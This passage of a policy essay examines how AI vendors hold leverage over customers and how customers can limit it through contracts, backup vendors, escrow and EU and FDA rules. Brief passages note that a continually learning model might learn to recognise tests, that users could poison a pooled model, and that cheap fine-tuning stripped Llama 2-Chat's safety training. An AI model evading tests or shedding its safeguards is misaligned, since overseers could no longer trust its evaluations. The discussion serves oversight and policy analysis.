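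So the economics favor large organizations only if adapters cannot hold what a model learns on the job. Fang and colleagues' adapters forgot much of what they had learned within 80 sessions, which is some reason to doubt that adapters can. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an essay by Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that memory and adapters could handle the kind of preferences Patel wants a model to learn, but not radical changes. If he is right, even the retailer could afford a personal model. An ordinary cloud company could run an open-weight base model for the retailer and many other customers, so none of them would have to depend on a frontier vendor.

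### The case for large customers

Pathways AI argues that large companies will gain more than AI vendors. The most valuable data that models have not yet trained on is inside these companies, in records of work, operating procedures and financial models. Vendors can pay former investment bankers to write similar material, but the bankers' knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave the job. A company that lets a vendor train on its records may help competitors learn to do the same work, so it has good reason to keep those records private.

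The essay's evidence is that most large companies did not use Claude Fable when it came out, even though it was much more capable than earlier models, because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days instead of deleting it immediately. This suggests that companies will give up some quality to protect their data. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if refusing put them further behind every year, as Patel expects it would.

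Pathways AI adds that companies do better when they combine models from several vendors, since one model can make up for another's weaknesses. Claude and ChatGPT can share the same text memory, but a company that wants both to learn by updating their weights has to pay to train each one. This may keep companies using text memory for longer.

Cursor used its own data to train a coding model, Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of the price. Because the base model is open-weight, Cursor holds the weights and keeps the improvements from training. But Cursor's users still depend on the company, because their feedback goes into a model that it controls. Training on user feedback made Cursor less dependent on its suppliers and gave it an advantage over companies with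 fewer users.

This would spread power to only some customers. Pathways AI itself expects larger firms and more concentrated markets, and describes investors buying up companies partly to combine their data. A bank with unique records could bargain with a vendor or train its own model. The retailer has little that a vendor could not learn from another shop, and Pathways AI warns that training on a single user's data may bring disappointing gains because models still learn little from each example.

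### Data network effects

Patel's first argument describes what people in business often call a data network effect, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's data. Pooled learning is the first kind, like Google Maps, where each driver's phone improves the traffic forecast for everyone. Separate learning is the second kind, like a Nest thermostat, which learns from one user's home and so becomes harder for that user to replace but no better for a new buyer.

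In their model, two firms compete on price in every period. The value of a firm's product to customers is

value = s + f(N)

where s is what the product is worth without any learning, N is the firm's accumulated experience, and f shows how much that experience adds. At some point, f stops rising because the firm has learned all it can from customers. When learning is across users, a firm that wins one period has a growing advantage and wins every later one. It may still have to sell below cost at first to get there, because its rival also knows how valuable the early customers are.

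Hagiu and Wright find that, all else equal, the leading firm earns less if products learn separately for each customer. Customers who know they will become locked in want the losing firm to stay competitive, so the winner has to offer them a better price. If AI customers are as farsighted, separate learning will bring vendors less profit than Patel expects. But Hagiu and Wright assume that customers have complete information, and a retailer signing up for its first AI assistant may not realize how hard it will be to leave.

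If a product learns only across users or only within each user, customers do not necessarily care which vendor others will choose in the future. They do care if the product keeps improving while they use it, or if it learns in both ways. A hosted model with pooled weights and a personal adapter would meet both conditions. The retailer would then be tied to its vendor and depend on the experience of that vendor's other customers, so it would want to join the vendor it expects others to join, and a vendor could win partly because customers expected it to.

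In a later policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. An entrant with less data can still win if it learns more from each customer, since it can afford to charge less at first. In AI, a laboratory with a better learning method could overtake one with more users.

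### How much a larger share is worth

Suppose two vendors have 60% and 40% of all the experience, E, that AI models have gained from use. If quality is k times the natural logarithm of experience, the leader is ahead by

k × ln(0.6E) − k × ln(0.4E) = k × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41k

E cancels out, so the gap stays the same however much both vendors learn. If quality is instead k times experience, the gap is 0.6kE − 0.4kE = 0.2kE, which grows with E.

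| Total experience, E | Gap if quality is k × ln(experience) | Gap if quality is k × experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41k | 2k |
| 100 | 0.41k | 20k |
| 1,000 | 0.41k | 200k |

With the logarithm, the leader can widen its lead only by increasing its share of all experience. It would need a 73% share to be ahead by 1k and an 88% share to be ahead by 2k. A late release would also matter less over time. If two vendors gain experience at the same rate but one starts four months later, the later one is 0.41k behind when its rival has been learning for a year and 0.18k behind after two years. With the straight line, it would always be four months' worth of learning behind.

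### Evidence on returns to experience

Search engines have learned from their users for decades. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's records from Bing to study how the results for new queries improved as Bing collected more data. The relationship was logarithmic, so each additional amount of data helped less. They estimated that with Google's data, Bing's users would click on a result 24.8% of the time instead of 23.5%. That is a small gain, given that Google has about 90% of the world market, though Allcott and colleagues call this part of their study more speculative because it needs strong assumptions.

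Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, for *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data. More data barely improved the results for popular queries but substantially improved those for rare ones. Cliqz was about as good as Google on popular queries and much worse on rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic. A larger share of experience could help an AI vendor in the same way, by giving it more examples of unusual problems.

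Studies of machine learning also find diminishing returns. A common formula, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the model's error, L∞ is the error that remains however much it learns, C is the amount of data or computing, and A and α are constants. *LUMOS* (2025) measured an α of 0.048 for a model that predicts what users will do next, so doubling the data reduced the error by only about 3.3%. With a 60–40 split, the leader's error would be about 2% lower than its rival's. For language models, *LUMOS* cites values of around 0.3, which would make the leader's avoidable error about 11% lower. The absolute gap would shrink as both vendors learned more.

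Additional user data can also bring almost no further improvement. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) reports that a model of user behavior gained little from data beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of history. If AI assistants behaved the same way, several vendors could reach that level, and the largest would have almost no advantage from its extra users.

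In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself expected diminishing returns. He wrote that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He also expected competitors to work out how a new learning feature was built and copy it. Earlier advantages that people thought would be self-reinforcing, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. Diminishing returns are hard to reconcile with his August prediction of accelerating returns, unless the remaining rare cases are very valuable.

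In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright point out that driver-assistance software may reach 90% accuracy fairly quickly, but much of its value comes from the last few points, which take far more data. Much of the value in long AI tasks also comes from the last few points of accuracy. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time, compared with 61% for an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time. A logarithmic gain in accuracy can therefore be worth much more to a software company than to a retailer.

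None of these studies covers a general-purpose model that learns continually, because no such product exists. They suggest that the logarithm fits common tasks better, but that a larger share of experience could bring a lasting advantage on rare or long ones. Pooled learning would then give the leading vendor a moderate advantage in quality, and separate learning would make it harder for customers to leave. Customers of hosted models would gain better models but little or no bargaining power. The lack of continual learning strengthens vendors mainly against customers that hold their own weights, because only those customers would keep the improvements.

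Learning might also make AI models more varied. Patel notes that today's few leading models are similar because they train on much the same data, and expects them to diverge as they gain different experience. Varied models would be less likely to fail the same customers in the same way at the same time. But customers would find it harder to replace one model with another, which would give each vendor more power over prices.

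### Testing a model that keeps changing

Models that learn on the job could give customers more independence but reduce oversight. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single static base model. The move away from static models may be gradual. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, describes vendors fine-tuning on real work every week and later every day. Daily updates would still leave a fixed version to test each night, but nobody could repeat a full evaluation that often. The hypothetical company spends $360,000 on testing and reviewing failures for one change of model.

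Cheaper nightly tests could miss a slow change. Suppose a vendor approves a model that refuses 99% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and learning then lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points a day. A test with 1,000 new prompts has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so it couldn't reliably detect the change from one night to the next. After 90 days, the model would refuse only 90% of the requests. Comparing each night's result with the approved version's, instead of the previous night's, would probably reveal the change within about two weeks.

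The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such a limit, with a new evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the version that was tested. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learns and separating the parts that hold safety behavior from the parts that learn. Each idea has gaps; for example, a model might learn to recognize tests, and researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking how a model's internal workings change as it learns. Patel thinks inspecting vendors monthly or quarterly would make more sense than inspecting them once before release.

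Pooled learning is in one respect the easiest design to inspect, because there is only one model, but a mistake in that model reaches every customer. If some users poisoned it, the vendor could go back to last month's version, but every customer would lose a month of useful learning. With separate adapters, the vendor could reset one customer's adapter without affecting the others.

If customers held the weights, a regulator would have to examine thousands of different models instead of a few. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally, though its developer had prevented this and the agent never intended it. The agent controls what the model becomes but knows much less than the developer about how to test it. Courts would have to decide whether the agent, the developer or the company that adapted the model for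 insurers was responsible.

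## Contracts, technical measures and laws that limit vendor leverage

Customers can reduce their dependence on a vendor without waiting for models that learn on the job. They can negotiate contract terms, keep alternatives ready or run a model themselves. Each measure limits only some of a vendor's four powers, which are altering a model, withholding improvements, withdrawing a model and setting its price.

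| Measure | Powers it limits | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Altering | The customer has to plan its own upgrades | Filters and routing can still change, and the vendor can retire the snapshot |
| Notice and rollback rights | Altering, withdrawing | A higher price or a longer commitment, if the vendor agrees at all | Rollback ends when the old version does |
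| Customer acceptance tests | Altering | Test cases and staff time | Rare or hidden faults |
| Second vendor kept ready | Withdrawing, pricing, partly withholding | Testing two models all the time | Both vendors may impose the same terms |
| Prompts, notes and examples in the customer's own files | Withdrawing, pricing | Upkeep | The next model may use them less well |
| Weights in escrow | Withdrawing | Fees, plus computers to run the model | The conditions for release may never arise |
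| Vendor's weights on the customer's computers | Altering, withdrawing | Hardware, staff and security | The license may expire |
| Open-weight fallback | Withdrawing, pricing | Hardware or rented chips, plus testing | The model starts out months behind |

A vendor's power to withhold new versions is the hardest to limit. The vendor can promise by contract to give a customer new versions on the same day as everyone else, but only while the contract lasts. OpenAI, for example, planned to deny Cursor new models from the day it gave notice. The only real protection is another vendor with a model about as good.

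### What to put in a contract

A small business usually has to accept a vendor's standard terms, but a bank or a hospital group may be able to negotiate. A notice clause should cover changes to filters, routing and default settings as well as model retirement, because a clause limited to retirement would miss most of the changes that have caused trouble. A rollback right needs an end date. For example, if the vendor must keep the old version running for 60 days after each update, a customer that finds a fault in the first week can return to the old version while the vendor fixes the new one.

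Acceptance tests limit vendor leverage further because the customer receives an update only after it passes. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude Gov this way, but it runs its own copies of the model. When the vendor hosts the model, it has to agree to keep serving the old version until the customer accepts the new one, which ties up chips.

The remedy a customer gets when something goes wrong also matters. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A refund of a month's fees would compensate the retailer, perhaps with a few hundred dollars, but it would not bring back the shoppers whose refunds the assistant wrongly refused.

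### A frozen version ages

Fixed snapshots, escrow and customer-run copies all preserve a model that the customer has already tested, but the model's knowledge and abilities fall behind over time. It also becomes easier to attack, because people find new ways to trick it and the vendor may fix those weaknesses only in later versions.

The best open-weight model trails the best closed one by about three months on Raschka's measure. After two years, a customer that downloads it and never replaces it will be about two years and three months behind, if closed models keep improving at the same pace. That gap may be acceptable for answering refund questions, but it probably isn't for finding security holes in software, because attackers will have newer models.

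The software industry has long used escrow, in which a neutral company holds a copy of a program's source code and gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A vendor could deposit a model's weights in the same way, along with the software needed to run them. No frontier vendor appears to have publicly agreed to this, probably because the weights are its most valuable asset. The customer would also need enough chips to run the model when the weights are released to it. Escrow therefore best suits a customer that could not function without a particular model and already has access to a data center.

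### Keeping an alternative ready

A second vendor is the most useful measure for most businesses, because it limits both what the first vendor can charge and the damage from a cutoff. The hypothetical company that spends $2 million a year on a hosted model pays $100,000 a year for this protection. Much of that pays for repeated tests, because a backup that nobody has tested in a year may not work.

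Software can make the switch itself easy, but Hopkins and colleagues point out that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to move. Portable prompts and notes reduce that cost but don't eliminate it. A customer should also record the reason for each instruction, so that whoever adapts the prompt later can tell which lines state business rules and which only correct for the old model's quirks.

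The right backup for a customer depends on the threat it faces. During the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer could have switched to one of those. Switching to another model from the same vendor would not have helped Windsurf, whose problem was with Anthropic itself.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends checking model names, aliases, routing and fallback rules for anything that still points to a suspended model. It also warns that a substitute may need a new review of data handling and promises to customers. Without that review, an automatic fallback can send confidential records to a company that nobody has approved.

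### Replaceable models for armed forces

Wei and Shu turn the idea of a ready alternative into a design for a whole military system. Their goal is "decision sovereignty", which means that the state keeps control of six things even when it buys its models from companies:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when a model changes or rolls back
- what the system refuses to do or passes to a person
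- the records of what happened
- final approval of any action

In this design, commercial models only do analysis, such as summarizing reports or suggesting options. They return results in a common format so that the rest of the system doesn't depend on one vendor's quirks. State-owned software sends each task to a model, checks the result against the state's rules and passes it to a person. No model's output can trigger an attack by itself. The software also records the model version, the prompt and any human intervention, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision and operators can return to an earlier version.

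The design includes "degraded modes", or plans for working when a model becomes unavailable. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They also warn about a slower kind of dependence, in which staff get used to what one vendor's model will and won't do and start to treat those limits as their own policy.

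The proposal would work best against withdrawal and unannounced changes. It would do less about withholding, because the state would still need someone to train better models. A common format would also make outputs look alike without making them equally reliable. Two models might both label a vehicle "hostile, 80% confidence" even though one is right far less often than the other, so the army would have to test each replacement before trusting it.

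Wei and Shu have not publicly built or tested the system. It is based on a framework called the Energetic Paradigm, whose internal methods they withhold as trade secrets, and Shu works at an institute named after the framework. However, most of the system's parts are ordinary good practice, and a hospital could adopt them without the rest.

### Building a component from public data

An organization can also replace part of a vendor's system with a model it trained itself. Project Greenhouse, at the University of Waterloo, did this with a reranker for search results. Lin and colleagues first trained a language model from scratch on a public text collection, then fine-tuned it on a public set of search questions to score how well a document answers a query.

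Under one definition, a model is "fully open and sovereign" only if anyone could rebuild it from public data, code and settings. Most open-weight models don't meet this definition because their developers don't publish the training data. A team that has only the weights can't correct a problem in the data and train the model again, so it has to work around whatever the original developer did.

Choosing a reranker helped because it scores one document at a time, so the team could test each new version on a fixed list of documents without reprocessing the whole collection. A reranker also fits into an existing search system with little extra work. A hospital could use one to choose which passages of its treatment guidelines to show a model, and no vendor could retire it.

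The project shows that a small team can build such a component, but it is too new to show what maintaining one for years would take. Someone would have to keep up the skills, rerun the training and check the results as medical vocabulary changed. Lin and colleagues expect the first complete search systems to be hybrids, perhaps with a proprietary frontier model coordinating the work and writing the answer; in that case, the hospital would own its reranker but still depend on a vendor for the most difficult part.

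### A hospital with 90 days

Suppose a hospital discharges 160 patients a day and uses a hosted model to draft their discharge summaries, which doctors correct and sign. The vendor announces that the model will stop working in 90 days and recommends a replacement.

| Days | Work | What the hospital needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Find every program that requests the model, and ask whether requests will fail or go to another model after day 90 | A list of its software and the model names in it |
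| 11–30 | Run 600 old cases through the vendor's replacement and a second vendor's model | Cases that doctors have already marked, and an approved second vendor |
| 31–45 | Adjust the prompts and repeat the failed cases | Prompts and notes in its own files |
| 46–65 | Run the better model alongside the old one on every discharge, while doctors use only the old drafts | Software that can send one request to two models |
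| 66–80 | Move a few wards at a time, and move them back if errors rise | A setting that changes the model for each ward |
| 81–90 | Deal with delays | Nothing, if the earlier steps went to plan |

Running both models for a period gives the hospital enough cases to compare their error rates. If the old model makes a serious error in 2% of drafts, the hospital would want to know if the new one does so in 3%. With separate cases for each model, it would need about 3,800 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It has only 600 old cases, but 20 days of discharges would add the other 3,200. Checking the extra drafts at three minutes each would take 160 hours of doctors' time.

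Some of the preparation can't be done in 90 days. If a hospital's security, privacy and legal reviews of a new vendor take 120 days and it starts them when the notice arrives, it will finish a month after the shutdown. It will have to accept the first vendor's replacement, whatever its price or quality, or do without. The hospital could mark 600 cases after the notice, but at 20 minutes each this would take 200 hours and delay everything else.

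A contractual right to buy another 60 days would give the unprepared hospital just enough time to finish the 120-day review, with 30 days left for testing. Running an open-weight model itself would also work, but only if the hospital already owned suitable servers or could rent them.

As a last resort, doctors can write the summaries themselves. At ten extra minutes per summary, this would add about 27 hours of work a day. The hospital should know this figure in advance so it can work out how much it can afford to spend on a backup.

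### European rules on leaving a cloud service

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits how hard a cloud provider can make it for customers to leave. A provider can require at most two months' notice before a switch begins. The switch should then take no more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend the period once. Throughout, the provider has to keep the contracted service running and help with the move. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for switching.

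The EU Data Act's coverage of AI services is less clear. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, the lawyer Gauci argues that a model sold to businesses through an API and billed by the token is hard to exclude, because the customer is in effect buying computing. An ordinary consumer chatbot probably falls outside the rules. A system built mostly for one customer is exempt from several of the rules, including the ban on switching charges.

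Lawyers also disagree about whether the right to switch lets customers end a contract early. DLA Piper (2025) reads the law as letting covered customers end any contract early, though the provider may charge a termination penalty it disclosed beforehand. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* treats the question as unsettled, since the law might only require providers to transfer the customer's data. The amendments it describes, which EU governments were still negotiating in 2026, would expressly allow proportionate termination penalties and exempt some older contracts.

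Even on the generous reading, the law would save most AI customers little money. The hypothetical company would spend $600,000 to change vendor, but none of that is a fee to its old vendor, so the ban on switching charges wouldn't reduce its bill for tests, approvals and new tool connections. The right to export data in a machine-readable format might reduce the $40,000 it set aside for stored conversations and unfinished jobs. Providers don't have to hand over trade secrets or anything that intellectual property law protects, so the old vendor could probably keep encrypted reasoning. Gauci finds no way for customers to obtain model weights under the law.

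The law also does not give customers a right to keep a particular model. A customer could start a switch and argue that the vendor must keep the retiring model running until the switch is complete. The vendor would probably reply that its contract promises access to models in general and that a newer one is available.

### Rules on documentation and medical devices

The EU's AI Act requires a model's maker to give firms that build on the model documentation explaining its abilities and limitations, and to keep that documentation up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The documentation's required contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, and how it works with other software.

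A voluntary code of practice fills in some details. Companies that sign it agree to update the documentation after material changes, keep it for at least ten years, and normally send it within 14 days when a firm that builds on the model requests it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). This would help the retailer's software supplier find out what had changed. But the duty to keep documentation current does not require a company to warn customers before a change or let them refuse it, and the company may still have the old documentation years after the old model is gone.

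According to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, the EU postponed the Act's stricter duties for the high-risk uses listed in its third annex, such as ranking job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

American law has a more direct rule on updates, but only for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that reads chest scans could get advance permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as each version passes the agreed tests.

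This is close to an acceptance test with legal force, and it lets the manufacturer improve the device without letting it make any change it likes. But it binds the manufacturer, not the company that supplies the underlying model. If a device relied on a hosted model and the vendor retired that model, the plan would not keep it running. Replacing the whole model would probably be too large a change for most plans, so the manufacturer might need to submit a new application. The FDA aims to review a 510(k), a common type of device application, within 90 days, not counting time the manufacturer spends answering questions. That would use up the hospital's notice period before anyone had tested the replacement. A tool that only drafts discharge paperwork may not count as a medical device.

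Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but none of the terms reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives customers notice of updates, a right to keep an old version, or a minimum period before a version is retired. The article describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. These might catch a dangerous update before release. The accord is also voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms.

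### When a limit delays a repair

A customer's right to delay an update can also delay a safety fix. Suppose the hospital's model has a known fault that affects one draft in 1,000, and the vendor offers a repaired version. During a 30-day acceptance test, the hospital would produce 4,800 drafts with the old model, and about five would have the fault.

Installing the repair immediately is also risky. If there is a 10% chance that the new version has a different fault that affects one draft in 50 and would go unnoticed for 30 days, that fault would produce 96 faulty drafts, so the expected number is 10% × 96, or about ten. The hospital should test first. But if the known fault affected one draft in 200, waiting would produce 24 faulty drafts, and the hospital should install the repair right away.

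A sensible contract would let the vendor act immediately against a serious danger if it tells customers what it changed and keeps the previous version in case the fix goes wrong. These conditions matter because "safety" is a broad term. Anthropic described its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 as safeguards, so a broad safety exception with no duty to disclose would have allowed them.

Customer-held weights raise a more serious problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that a developer can monitor the use of a hosted model, block abusers, update its safeguards and shut it down, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used low-rank fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore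 reveals little about the altered versions people may make. The paper proposes keeping frontier models behind hosted services or other controlled access, and publishing the weights of less capable ones.

The abilities that Toh and Jain want developers to keep are largely the ones that give vendors leverage over honest customers. A contract can limit that leverage somewhat by letting a vendor block an abusive account at once but requiring months of notice before it withdraws a model from everyone else. This compromise isn't possible when customers hold the weights and the vendor has no control over their copies, because the vendor then can't stop a criminal from using a stolen copy.

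Giving a model's weights to one identified customer is much safer than publishing them, but the risk of theft grows with the number of copies. If each customer has a 1% chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10% with ten customers and more than 99.9% with 1,000. Vendors could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved chips. But if those chips needed a regular key from the vendor, the vendor could again disable the model by withholding the key.

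Holding closed frontier weights may therefore be suitable for a few very secure customers, such as an army, but not for every retailer or hospital. Smaller customers that want to hold their own weights can use open-weight models. This adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, because anyone can already download them.
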